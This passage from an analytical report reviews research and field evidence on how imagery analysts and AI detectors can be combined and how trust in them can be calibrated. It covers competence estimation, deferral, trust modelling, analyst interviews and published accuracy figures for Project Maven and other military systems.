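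An ensemble is several models that engineers train separately and then compare. If four out of five detectors mark an object as an aircraft, that detection deserves less trust than one made by all five. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble by running one network several times with random parts switched off. Both methods need more computing than a second network. Agreement can also mislead, since five detectors trained without images of snow may all mistake the same snowbank for an aircraft.

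### Tests for unfamiliar images

*PaRCE* (2024) defines a classifier's competence as the probability that its answer is correct for a particular image. A classifier can estimate this only for images like those it trained on, so the calculation also needs the chance that the image is familiar:

competence = P(right if familiar) × P(familiar) + P(right if unfamiliar) × P(unfamiliar)

Familiar images give no basis for estimating P(right if unfamiliar). *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation* (2019) sets this probability to zero, which makes the result a cautious lower bound. If a flag has a 90% chance of being right on a familiar image, and the image has a 60% chance of being familiar, the estimate is 54%. Under the trade-off assumed earlier, an analyst should accept a flag unchecked only if the estimate is above 80%, so this one needs a check. The method also lets the user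 set how large an error is acceptable. For example, someone counting aircraft might accept a wrong type, while someone looking for fighters would not.

There are at least two ways to test whether an image is familiar to a classifier. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder trains on the same images as the classifier, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) measures how far the image's features lie from those of each class in the training data and converts the distances into a probability.

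The autoencoder method can also score separate regions of an image. On an airfield, it might show that the runway looks familiar but the snow-covered apron does not. This could help analysts search areas where the detector found nothing, starting with the unfamiliar ones. But familiarity doesn't guarantee a right answer, because a good decoy is built to look like a real fighter.

Military developers are interested in such measures too. A 2022 poster on Smart Sensor, a US programme to put AI on surveillance drones, mentions a competency measure that adjusts ordinary confidence for how the machine trained on the task. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab is a partner in the programme. The poster gives no test results for the measure.

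### Predicting how a mission will go

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning in 2019. It aimed to build systems that predict how well they will perform in particular conditions and report this clearly to their human partners.

DARPA also partly funded a study of a simulated surveillance drone. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, gave the drone 60 seconds to fly within 25 metres of as many of six targets as it could. Before each mission, software simulated 25 flights in the expected wind. The operator chose a minimum acceptable result, such as three targets, and the software calculated an outcome assessment from −1 to 1:

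outcome assessment = (U − L) / (U + L)

L is the average shortfall below the minimum, counting successful flights as zero. U is the average margin above it, counting failed flights as zero and adding one to the margin of each successful flight. Suppose that five of the 25 flights visit four targets, ten visit three, five visit two and five visit one. With a minimum of three, U is (5 × 2 + 10 × 1)/25 = 0.8 and L is (5 × 1 + 5 × 2)/25 = 0.6. The assessment is (0.8 − 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.14, which the software would report as "fair".

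This number isn't a probability, since 60% of the flights met the minimum. If the ten failed flights had visited no targets, the success rate would still have been 60%, but the assessment would have dropped to −0.2. An operator who reads the label as a chance of success could therefore misjudge it.

| Operator's question | Calm air | Wind of 7 metres per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will at least 40% of the battery be left? | Very good | Very bad |
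| Will it reach a target within 20 seconds? | Very good | Very good |
| Will it visit at least three targets? | Very good | Fair |
| Will it visit at least four targets? | Very bad | Very bad |

The answers are sensible, but they concern how well the drone flies, not how well it recognises what it photographs. No one used the reports in this study. Simulating the flights took about 47 seconds, nearly as long as the mission, so the drone could not easily update its assessment if the wind changed. Unlike a ground robot, a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop while software recalculates.

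An earlier study, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), tested such reports on 155 online workers, who guided a robot across a grid with hidden craters. Workers could drive the robot themselves, let it drive or abandon the task. They failed significantly less often when they saw an accurate assessment than when they saw none, perhaps partly because they abandoned more tasks. Their trust ratings barely changed. This is a good result for trust calibration, because the reports helped people decide when to rely on the robot without making them trust it more in general.

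### Testing analysts

An agency can estimate an analyst's competence by mixing test images with known answers into ordinary work. It needs separate hit and false-alarm rates for each kind of object and sensor, because overall accuracy depends on what share of the test images contain a target. For example, half the images in a test might show a helicopter. One analyst finds 95% of the helicopters and wrongly reports one in 25% of the other images, while a second finds 75% and wrongly reports one in 5%. Both are right 85% of the time. If only 1% of real images show a helicopter, the first analyst would be right about 75% of the time and the second about 95%, although the first would still find more of the helicopters.

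Measured competence depends heavily on the test images. In a 2021 experiment, 417 online workers searched satellite images for every object of the same type as a sample picture, such as a helicopter or a storage tank. They found 68% of the objects, and 34% of their marks were wrong. A statistical model of the results predicted that people would find more than 90% of objects at least 100 pixels across, but less than 80% of those under about 66 pixels, which made up half of the objects. The likelihood of finding an object varied about four times as much between images as between people. Two analysts' scores are therefore hard to compare unless both saw the same images or equally difficult ones.

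A follow-up found that 249 workers did better when objects were sharp and matched the colour of the sample. Their ratings of image difficulty reflected sharpness but not colour match, so people don't notice everything that makes them miss objects. An agency could use size, sharpness and colour to predict where its analysts will struggle, though it would have to measure the effects again. The workers were not analysts, and the instructions did not define what counted as the same type.

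Asking analysts how good they are takes less work than measuring their accuracy, but it may be better to ask about the image in front of them than about their ability in general. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) found no statistical relation between people's stated confidence and their accuracy in a small study of income prediction. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) found that accuracy did vary with confidence when people rated their confidence as low, medium or high for each photograph. The two studies used different tasks, so this comparison is loose.

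### Who should decide

Suppose an analyst is right on 85% of optical images and 60% of radar images, while a detector is right on 80% and 75%. The table shows the result for 100 images of each kind.

| | Analyst right | Detector right | Who should decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 optical images | 85 | 80 | Analyst |
| 100 radar images | 60 | 75 | Detector |
| All 200 images | 145 | 155 | 160 right if each decides the kind they read better |

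If the analyst and the detector divide the images by sensor, they get 80% right, compared with 77.5% for the detector alone and 72.5% for the analyst alone. Someone who looked only at the totals would give every image to the detector and get five fewer right.

This assumes the agency knows all four percentages, but a short test can't establish them. If the analyst got 17 of 20 optical test images right, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 64% to 95%. The detector's 80% is well inside that range, so the test can't show which is better. Even if the agency knew the detector's rate exactly, it would need about 250 test images to distinguish 85% from 80%.

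The comparison is easier to settle for radar images because the gap between analyst and detector is larger. If an analyst got 12 of 20 right, their true accuracy could still just match the detector's 75%, but the same success rate on about 35 images would rule that out. An agency with few test images should therefore look for large gaps first, because small gaps take far more testing to find and a wrong choice does less harm when the true gap is small.

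Results from similar analysts can also help estimate an analyst's accuracy. Suppose that the unit averages 78% on optical images and the agency gives that average the weight of 40 test images. The estimate for an analyst who got 17 of 20 right would then be (17 + 0.78 × 40)/60, or 80%. This guards against overreacting to a lucky test, but it would underrate an exceptional analyst until more results come in.

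### Comparing the two chances case by case

Ma and colleagues estimated a person's chance of being right on each new case from only 20 earlier decisions. The task was to predict from five facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Software turned each person's 20 answers into a set of rules, which the person could correct. For a new case, it found the ten most similar cases with known answers, used the rules to predict what the person would have said about each, and calculated:

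chance of being right = average of [w × result + (1 − w) × 0.5], where w = 2 / (2 + distance)

The result is 1 if the predicted answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An identical case has a distance of 0 and counts fully. At a distance of 2, a right answer counts as 0.75 and a wrong one as 0.25, so less similar cases move the estimate towards 0.5.

In a test with 30 online workers, the estimates correlated moderately with people's actual accuracy (r = 0.48). The choice of whom to follow matters when only the person or only the AI is right. In those cases, following whichever had the higher estimated chance of being correct gave the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 67% for following the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70%.

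The main experiment tested three ways of using the estimates with 293 participants. The first showed the person's and the AI's chances of being right. The second asked for the person's answer first when the person was more likely to be right, and otherwise showed the AI's answer immediately. The third hid the AI's answer when the person was more likely to be right. Ma and colleagues report that all three led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong.

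To use this method, an agency would have to describe each image by features such as the sensor, the object's size, blur and snow, because images do not come with five facts already in a table. These features might not capture what makes an image difficult. Many analysts would also find it hard to write down rules for recognising a helicopter.

### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel described in 2018, a model learns when to hand a case over to a person. Its training data include past human decisions as well as correct answers, so it can learn to answer the cases it handles better than the person and hand over the rest. A rule that hands over only the model's least confident cases does not account for whether the person would do better on them.

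The rule can also account for the analyst's time. Suppose an agency counts each image an analyst reads as one-tenth of an error. The analyst in the example makes 15 errors per 100 optical images, and reading those images adds the equivalent of ten more, for a total of 25. The detector makes 20 errors, so the agency should leave the optical images to the detector even though the analyst reads them more accurately.

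Deferral requires many recorded decisions from an analyst, and what the model learns from them may not apply to another analyst. It also works only on what the software examines. A detector that can refer its detections to an analyst, but not the areas where it found nothing, would never refer an aircraft it missed.

### Combining both answers

Deferral uses one answer and discards the other, while Bayesian combination uses both. Suppose the analyst reports an aircraft on a radar image and the detector finds none. Suppose also that the analyst is right 60% of the time and the detector 75%, whether or not an aircraft is present, and that their errors are independent. If aircraft are present half the time, the odds of an aircraft start at 1 to 1. The analyst's report multiplies them by 60/40, or 1.5, and the detector's negative result divides them by 75/25, or 3. The odds are now 1 to 2, so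 there is probably no aircraft.

Now suppose the analyst is highly confident about a quarter of the radar images and is right on 80% of those. A confident report of an aircraft multiplies the odds by 4 instead of 1.5, so the chance of an aircraft is 57% even when the detector finds nothing. Following the analyst on those images and the detector on the rest raises accuracy from 75% to about 76%. The gain is small because this analyst is rarely both confident and right when the detector is wrong.

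Steyvers and colleagues tested a fuller version of this method. They had 145 people sort noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rate their confidence. Five neural networks sorted the same images. The researchers then used images with known answers to train a statistical model to combine one person's answer with one network's.

| Information in the combination | Accuracy, least noise | Accuracy, most noise |
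| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels alone | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Labels, typical errors and the person's confidence | 91.1% | 70.1% |
| Labels, typical errors and the network's scores | 92.8% | 73.8% |
| All of these | 93.3% | 74.8% |

The network's scores helped more than the person's confidence rating, probably because the network scored all 16 categories while the person gave only one rating. But asking for a confidence rating takes only a moment, and it improved the results at every noise level.

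People and networks also made fairly different errors. The correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. This is why adding a person to a network can help more than adding another network. But a correlation of 0.4 is still far from independence, and for the earlier analyst with a d′ of 1.5 and detector with a d′ of 2.0, it would lower their best combined d′ from 2.5 to about 2.1.

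Steyvers and colleagues found that a person paired with a network beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. Beating an unaided person is much easier. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can often do that just by following a more accurate AI, and that the more interesting case is when the pair also beats the AI.

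Software combined the people's answers with the network's here, so nobody had to judge how far to trust the network. That avoids the waste that Bartlett and McCarley saw when people combined the answers themselves. However, the statistical model treated all the people as equally skilled, because each had classified only a few of the images. Weighting each analyst individually would bring back the problem of small samples.

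### Predicting a person's trust

Some researchers also estimate how much a person currently trusts a machine, so that software can respond when trust is too high or too low. In *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues modelled the choices of 16 people who searched drone images. On each trial, people chose between an automatic aid that pointed to the target immediately but was right only 70% of the time, and a human commander's cue that was always right but took five seconds. Information about the number of sensors and the age of the data showed when the aid was likely to fail.

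The model uses instance-based learning, which means that it bases decisions on stored examples of earlier ones. Each example records the information shown, the choice, whether the aid was right and how long the search took. An example is easier to retrieve if it resembles the current case and has a high activation:

activation = ln(sum of t^−0.5 over all earlier uses), where t is the time since each use

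Activation fades with time and grows with repetition. The model combines the retrieved examples to estimate the search time with each aid, and picks the faster aid.

The model has no variable for trust, yet its choices were mostly similar to people's. When it had only the number of sensors or only the age of the data, it was worse than people at choosing the commander at the right moments. Both the model and the people overestimated the automatic aid's reliability. People also ignored the aid at the wrong times. When they had chosen it but didn't follow its arrow, the arrow was wrong only about a quarter of the time.

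Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) later used the model, in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, to predict how trust would respond to changes in the environment and some kinds of hostile interference. An agency could use such a model to predict how long analysts would keep trusting a detector after snow made it unreliable. But the data come from 16 people doing a task with helpful cues and immediate feedback, so the model is far from able to predict what one analyst will do.

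### The HRL experiment

Warmsley and colleagues combined self-assessment with trust prediction. In two rounds of eight people each, participants worked with two image classifiers, each correct on 80% of the images. One estimated its competence with the second network described above, and the other with its ordinary scores. For each of 50 images, the classifier displayed a message stating whether it needed assistance, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to take over and enter a label.

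| First round, average per 50 images | Ordinary scores | Learned self-assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier errors that people left uncorrected | 4.75 | 2.4 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Final labels that were right | 90% | 95% |

Participants trusted the classifier with learned self-assessment about 34% more than the one without it in the first round and 52% more in the second, or about 40% in the researchers' summary. Team performance improved by about 5%. The two classifiers were equally accurate, so the difference came from how well their requests for help matched their errors. Each made ten errors in 50 images, and participants corrected about 7.6 of them with learned self-assessment and 5.3 without.

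The sample was small, and all 16 participants were HRL engineers and scientists with experience of AI. The researchers also work for HRL and have applied for a patent on the technology. The effects were large enough to be statistically significant even with eight people, but this doesn't show that the participants are typical of imagery analysts.

The scoring rule probably exaggerated the difference between the classifiers. Participants saw a team score that gave 100 points for a good decision and none for a bad one. Taking over when the classifier was right earned nothing, even if the participant entered the right label, so an unnecessary check scored the same as a wrong answer. By that rule, the first-round scores work out to about 87 with self-assessment and 72 without, a gap three times as large as the gap in accuracy. Seeing the lower score may itself have reduced trust. For analysts,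 an unnecessary check usually does much less harm than an error in a report.

The images were also easy for people. The researchers picked clear, high-contrast photographs of single objects such as cats, ships and trucks, and the results imply that participants labelled nearly all of them correctly when they took over. An analyst reading radar images might be right only 60% of the time. If that analyst took over in the same pattern, and the classifier's errors were no harder than other images, the team would be right about 86% of the time with self-assessment and 79% without. The second figure is slightly worse than the classifier alone. Good requests for help may matter even more when the person is less accurate, though the classifier's errors would often be on images that are hard for the analyst too.

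Warmsley and colleagues compared learned self-assessment only with raw scores, which are often overconfident. They did not test temperature scaling, a much simpler correction that might have achieved part of the gain. They also tested only familiar kinds of object, and they warn that no known method guarantees accurate self-assessment in new situations.

The trust predictor was typically within two points of participants' ratings on a 100-point scale. Participants rated their overall trust after every image with their previous rating on the screen, so the ratings probably changed slowly, which would make them easier to predict. The predictor also required data on whether the classifier had been right each time, which an agency often learns late or never.

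### Telling people where a model is weak

Behzad and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they know how well a model does on similar cases. In their experiment, 272 online participants predicted whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from a model that was right 80% of the time.

| Help | Right answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 78.0% |
| Model's answer | 79.0% |
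| Answer and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Answer and the model's confidence | 82.5% |
| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without help. People can tell which answers to doubt from a confidence score or the accuracy on similar cases, but not from an overall accuracy of 80%.

The researchers chose the model's errors so that half came with below-average confidence or accuracy on similar cases, which served as a warning, and half came with misleadingly high figures. Compared with people who saw only the model's answer, those who saw accuracy on similar cases had about 45% lower odds of accepting an error with a low figure, but nearly twice the odds of accepting one with a high figure. For those who saw confidence scores, the odds were about 40% lower when the score was low and nearly three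 times as high when it was high. Behzad and colleagues suggest that accuracy on similar cases calibrated trust slightly better, but the difference between the two displays was not statistically significant.

### Old estimates, scored analysts and misdirected trust

Competence estimates go out of date. An analyst who takes ten optical test images a week would need about 25 weeks to reach the 250 in the earlier example. In that time the detector may get a new version, the seasons will change, and the analyst will probably improve. Using only recent results keeps the estimate current but shrinks the sample and widens the interval. A sensible compromise is to keep old results but give them less weight.

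Analysts may also resent being scored, particularly if they think managers will use the results to rank them. They could avoid difficult images or take extra care with any that look like a test, and either would make the estimates less accurate. Ma and colleagues found few differences in how participants felt about the different displays, but their participants were online workers, who had no career at stake when they saw that the AI was more likely to be right. Wide intervals also make ranking unreliable, since the difference between scores of 17 and 15 out of 20 may be due to luck alone. An agency could show analysts their own results by sensor and object, and use them to assign work and training instead of judging performance.

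Software designed to change how much people trust it poses the greatest danger. Two of Ma and colleagues' displays were designed to use people's tendency to anchor on the first answer they see. The same technique pushes the analyst towards the detector's errors if the software overestimates the detector, and may hide a correct answer from the analyst if it overestimates the analyst. Openly showing the estimated chances of being correct is also risky, because, as Ma and colleagues warn, a doctor whose ability the software overestimates could become too confident in a diagnosis.

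In the first round of the HRL experiment, whenever a participant ignored a request for help, the software lowered the confidence level at which it would ask again. This avoids needless requests, but it responds to what people do rather than to whether the classifier was right. An analyst who ignored requests because of a deadline, or because they trusted the detector too much, would get fewer requests just when they needed more. Software could instead set the level from the detector's measured errors and the time and effort a check takes, and let analysts see when it changes.

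## Evidence from analysts' interviews and systems in use

Most of the people in the experiments were volunteers with little at stake. Researchers have also interviewed people who use AI in intelligence work, and officials and journalists have released a few accuracy figures for military detectors. This evidence comes from actual users and systems, but nobody controlled the conditions, and it is limited to what interviewees chose to recall and what officials chose to make public.

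### Thirty turning points

In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) studied 30 incidents in which intelligence professionals gained or lost trust in an AI system. The participants came from several intelligence disciplines and many parts of the US military and intelligence community. Each described one incident, except for one who described two.

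The interviews followed the critical incident technique, in which people describe a particular event instead of giving general opinions. Dorton and Stanley (2024) printed a shortened version of the questions in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)* and used it in eight further interviews with people in defence, intelligence, aviation and healthcare. The interviewer asks the person to think of an AI tool they really trust or distrust, and then of the event that changed their mind. They say whether it was clear why the AI did what it did, and what they do differently now. They also rate their trust before the event, after it and today, from 0 (everything the AI does is wrong) to 10 (everything it does is right).

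People remember such events well because they mattered. But an analyst who accepted a false alarm and never found out has no incident to describe, so the method probably underreports over-reliance. The interviews also contain no independent record of how often each system was right, so they can show why analysts' trust changed but not whether it came closer to matching the system's accuracy.

### What raised and lowered trust

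The two most common factors affecting trust were how well people understood the AI and how well it performed. Most incidents involved at least two factors. *Trustable AI*, by Dorton and Harper, breaks down the factors in nine early stories from naval intelligence.

| Factor | Four stories of gained trust | Five stories of lost trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding what the AI did and why | 3 | 5 |
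| Usefulness for the task | 3 | 3 |
| Endorsement by other people | 2 | 0 |
| Errors or false alarms | 0 | 3 |
| Predictability | 0 | 0 |

Nine stories are too few to rank the factors, but they include analysts who kept trusting a system despite its mistakes because they knew why it made them. One collector of signals intelligence found that a system was good at pointing out signals worth examining but poor at classifying them, and used it only for the first task. Lee and See call this specificity. An imagery analyst could similarly use a detector to find ships but ignore the ship types it assigns.

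Consistency also increased trust. One participant gained confidence in a poor algorithm because it made the same kinds of errors every time. An analyst can work around a detector that always mistakes fuel trucks for aircraft, but not one whose mistakes change with every update.

In these interviews, trust could also fall even when people thought the output was correct. Users of one geospatial tool saw a map coloured red, yellow and green and realised they didn't know whether red meant "stay away" or "take extra care". They lost trust because the tool didn't help them decide what to do.

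One story from the study shows how a software setting can mislead users who don't know about it. On an aircraft carrier off Virginia, a junior sailor reported that the software had identified a dangerous aircraft or missile. The officer in charge nearly called the crew to battle stations, then realised from the ship's location, the distance and other intelligence that the threat could not be there. The sailor didn't know that the software labelled every unidentified contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out.

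The software was working as its designers intended. Its threshold suited waters where threats were plausible and a miss could sink the ship, but not the coast of Virginia, where the base rate of such threats was close to zero. The officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section, and they needed nearly half the deployment to win it back. Dorton and Harper worried that the officer might hesitate over a real warning from the section.

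### What people did after losing trust

One user abandoned a search tool because it returned too many results, many of them irrelevant. Another used a system less often because it took hours a day to search its reports for anything useful.

Others kept the system and added checks. One team went through every line of data before running it, which took a lot of work. Another user asked a separate intelligence unit, which confirmed that the threat the AI had identified was in the area. The second check probably provided more information for less effort, because it relied on people who had not used the AI.

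In the account most relevant to imagery, developers removed the raw data from the screen when they added AI to a system. Users protested, because faint signals in the raw data had shown them where the AI was missing something, and the developers put the data back. An analyst who sees only a list of cropped detections likewise has no way to notice what the software missed. In the Missouri search for missile sites, for example, reviewers of the candidate list could not have found the site that the software had discarded.

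### How colleagues affect trust

Trust also depends on what other people do with a system. In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) reexamined the 30 incidents and found 27 cases in which it did.

| Stage | What other people did or failed to do | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before use | Involve users or subject experts in development | 10 |
| Before use | Label or enter data well | 7 |
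| During use | Confirm or dispute the output | 4 |
| During use | Know enough to notice the AI's errors | 2 |
| During use | Provide technical support | 1 |
| After use | Use the output properly | 2 |
| After use | Give users a way to report problems | 1 |

In one case, inexperienced analysts had to label a model's training data and could not answer "I don't know" or say how confident they were. The participant who described this distrusted the model. That distrust was justified, because a detector trained on forced guesses may be confident about objects that nobody could identify. If the same people label the test images, the test may hide the problem, because the evaluator counts agreement with a guess as correct.

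Two participants lost trust because their colleagues could no longer spot the AI's mistakes. They said people who depended on the AI had stopped learning or practising the skills needed to check it. Telling analysts to look harder will not restore skills they have lost. The lapses in the letter experiments were different, because workers there could do the task but sometimes didn't look.

Readers of an analyst's work can also spread an AI's error before analysts correct it. In one unit, the AI gave a number quickly, but analysts took a month or more to find the real answer. By then, people had passed on the AI's number and had to tell their bosses it was wrong. Another participant could not tell whether the AI had missed something or had flagged it and a person had dismissed the flag. An imagery unit could avoid this confusion by recording dismissed flags.

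A colleague's disagreement does not prove an error either. In one of the four cases of confirmation, analysts at another organisation said an output must be wrong, but it turned out to be right.

Dorton proposes adding colleagues' actions to the standard accounts of trust, which consider only the user, the machine and their surroundings. He concedes that the idea may be unnecessary in some cases, since bad labels could lower trust simply because they make the system perform worse. Both accounts give an analyst reason to find out who labelled the training images and how.

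### How much of this concerns imagery

Little of the interview evidence is about detections in images. The naval participants worked with sonar, radio and radar signals, geospatial tools and mixtures of sources. The early stories include two geospatial tools. One recommended routes to a ship's captain, who couldn't tell whether it was safe to override them. The other supported search-and-rescue planners, who didn't understand the method well enough to find errors caused by bad input data. Neither story describes an analyst deciding whether to accept a detection, such as a box drawn around an aircraft.

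The interviews with space-surveillance operators are even less directly about that decision. Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, interviewed eight people about MACHINA, software that schedules telescopes to observe satellites (the paper's participant table lists seven). Three were testing the software for its developers. The other five were future users, so they mostly described what they expected to need.

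They wanted to see the reasons for a schedule, preview it and look up an object's past movements. They also wanted people to keep control of priorities, because people may know about political events or changes in a commander's plans that the software has no information about. These wishes fit the naval stories, in which every loss of trust involved a lack of understanding, but they don't show whether such features would improve anyone's decisions.

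One operator wanted an alert when the system failed to detect a satellite it should have seen, with a suggestion of where the satellite might be. A similar alert could help imagery analysts when a detector unexpectedly finds nothing. If an apron has held six bombers every day for a month and the detector finds none today, an analyst should check the image, because the bombers may have left or the detector may have missed them under fresh snow.

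### Project Maven since 2017

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it. Its models marked vehicles and equipment in the footage. In *Sensing the Threat* (2026), Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, credits Maven's success to its narrow aim. She writes that it took on one useful task within the analysts' existing work, and that engineers kept improving the models on data from real missions. Pierson writes as an advocate, since she argues in the paper for much faster adoption of such tools.

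Maven has since expanded well beyond detection. Its main software, the Maven Smart System, combines many kinds of data and helps military staff choose targets and act on them. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a 2026 book on the project, says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that every US combatant command uses the system. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* describes an Army demonstration in which 20 people using it did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

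GZERO Media (2026) reports, citing Manson, that the system now takes in more than 179 data feeds. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before engineers added large language models, and about 5,000 afterwards.

The system has reportedly supported the 2026 war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president, according to Lawfare. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says the United States had not carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history.

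None of these numbers measures accuracy. A team of 20 that produces as many targets as a team of 2,000 may make fewer mistakes, more, or the same number. In 2017 the system drew a box on a video frame, and an analyst could check the box against the image. Now that the system has grown, a recommended target may also depend on a database entry and a language model's summary, which an analyst can't verify by checking the image.

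### Detection before the analyst looks

In a June 2026 speech, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, said that the agency's first step with a new image is to run computer vision on it. This helps analysts decide which images to look at, and they then work out what the objects it detects mean. According to MeriTalk, which reported the speech, NGA feeds the analysts' observations back into its AI systems.

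This arrangement can hide misses from the people who improve the model. If analysts open only the images that the detector selects, their observations will include many false alarms but few misses, and the next model will learn mostly from the false alarms. NGA could correct this by also sending analysts some randomly chosen images, but Baker did not say whether it does.

Pierson, by contrast, writes in a paper current to January 2026 that analysts across US intelligence and defence still scan images, identify objects and assess changes by hand, and treat automation as advice. Both accounts could be true, since software may run first on many images while analysts repeat much of its work. The two officials also had different purposes, with Baker presenting the agency's plans for AI and Pierson arguing that adoption is too slow.

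She wants the military and intelligence agencies to make machine detection the normal first step and to require analysts to give a reason for scanning by hand. This policy suits the desert in the earlier example better than the airfield, where the analyst's time was best spent searching the areas where the machine had detected nothing. Having to give a reason each time would discourage that search.

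NGA also buys detections from companies through a programme called Luno. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) reports that Maxar, a satellite company, won a contract under Luno A to detect aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars at many sites around the world. Maxar agreed to collect the images with its own satellites and a partner's, run the models and deliver the results within hours. The service also looks for trends and unusual activity.

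The details come from Maxar's announcement, which gives no precision, recall or false-alarm rate. An analyst who uses the service to follow trends also needs to know when the model changed, because a new version with higher recall could suddenly make an airfield look busier even though no aircraft had arrived.

### Accuracy figures from the field

The few public figures for military detectors are well below most benchmark scores.

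| System and conditions | Reported accuracy | Origin of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental Air Force model, new sensor and viewing angle | About 25% | An Air Force general, 2021 |
| Maven, overall | About 60%, against 84% for people | Pentagon data published by Bloomberg, 2024 |
| Maven, bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% | The same Pentagon data |
| Maven models in Afghanistan | 70% | Manson's book, 2026 |
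| The same kind of models in the Philippines | 30% | Manson's book, 2026 |

The 90% figure in the Air Force case was the model's own confidence, according to the original report by the news site Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Many accounts instead describe it as the accuracy people believed the model had. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, explained that the model first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor viewing from almost directly above. On the second task, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was still about 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

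The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show how much each contributed to the fall in accuracy. The program was also experimental. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy in "real conditions", which could lead readers to think the model failed in combat.

The high confidence was probably more dangerous than the low accuracy. Under the earlier assumptions, an analyst who believed the scores would accept 100 such flags unchecked and expect ten to be wrong. If 25% of the flags were right, 75 would be wrong. Temperature scaling could not have corrected these scores, because it can lower a score of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below 0.5. Testers would have needed labelled images from the new sensor to discover the problem.

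The 2024 comparison comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published and Military Times repeats. People correctly identified 84% of objects and Maven about 60%. If their errors were independent, both would correctly identify about 50 of every 100 objects, only the person about 34, only Maven about 10, and neither about 6. When only one was right, it would be the person 78% of the time. An analyst who knew nothing else should therefore have trusted their own reading when it differed from Maven's. With the more accurate aids in some of the experiments, the best choice was to trust the aid.

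That advice may not hold in bad weather. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in those conditions, but Military Times gives no matching figure for people, who would also find the images harder to read in haze or snow. The comparison also doesn't measure speed. A detector that is right 60% of the time can still help analysts choose which of 10,000 images to open first.

The review *Point, click, destroy* cites figures from Manson's book showing that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan managed 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty yellow ground. Models also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. A model learns the backgrounds and shapes in its training images, which explains both these problems and why benchmark scores fail to carry over to new conditions.

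"Accuracy" in all of these reports could mean precision, recall, or the share of objects that the model named correctly once someone had pointed them out. An analyst should concentrate on checking the model's detections if Maven's 60% is precision, but on searching the areas where it flagged nothing if the figure is recall.

The older figures also describe models that engineers have probably replaced. Detectors have improved since 2021 and 2024, and Maven's current models may be much more accurate. The public can't tell, because the US government does not say how well the main systems work, as Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment complained when he interviewed Manson in 2026. Analysts inside the government may have better figures. For analysts who don't, the published figures are a warning that detectors may be less accurate in new places and weather, but they are not a reliable estimate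 of how accurate their current detector is.

### Approval, outside testing, labels and training

*Human centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis*, a British government guide, lists basic questions from people who work with these systems, including how to know whether an AI is any good and how to measure it. A single analyst can't answer such questions from the detections on one image, so the agency has to help.

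One form of help is accreditation, in which an authority tests a model and approves it for particular uses. Albon (2025) reports in *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025* that, in March 2025, Whitworth wanted NGA to make progress on a standard government framework for evaluating the risks of AI models. NGA had also created two director posts for AI standards and programmes. Whitworth also aimed to build trust between analysts and their AI systems.

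A certificate of approval helps analysts only if it states its limits. One based on how Maven's models performed in Afghanistan would have been badly misleading in the Philippines. A useful certificate would list the sensor, type of ground, season and objects, with precision and recall for each combination tested. An analyst could then see, for example, that a detector is approved for ships in clear optical images but has not been tested on ships among sea ice.

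Updates make approval harder. Pierson complains that the usual approval process freezes a model, so it falls behind as opponents change their equipment and camouflage. She wants approvals that allow for retraining and continuous monitoring. But a new version can be better on average and still be worse on one type of aircraft, so an analyst who has learned a detector's weaknesses needs to know when they change. An agency could run every version on the same test images, add recent ones, and tell analysts which results changed.

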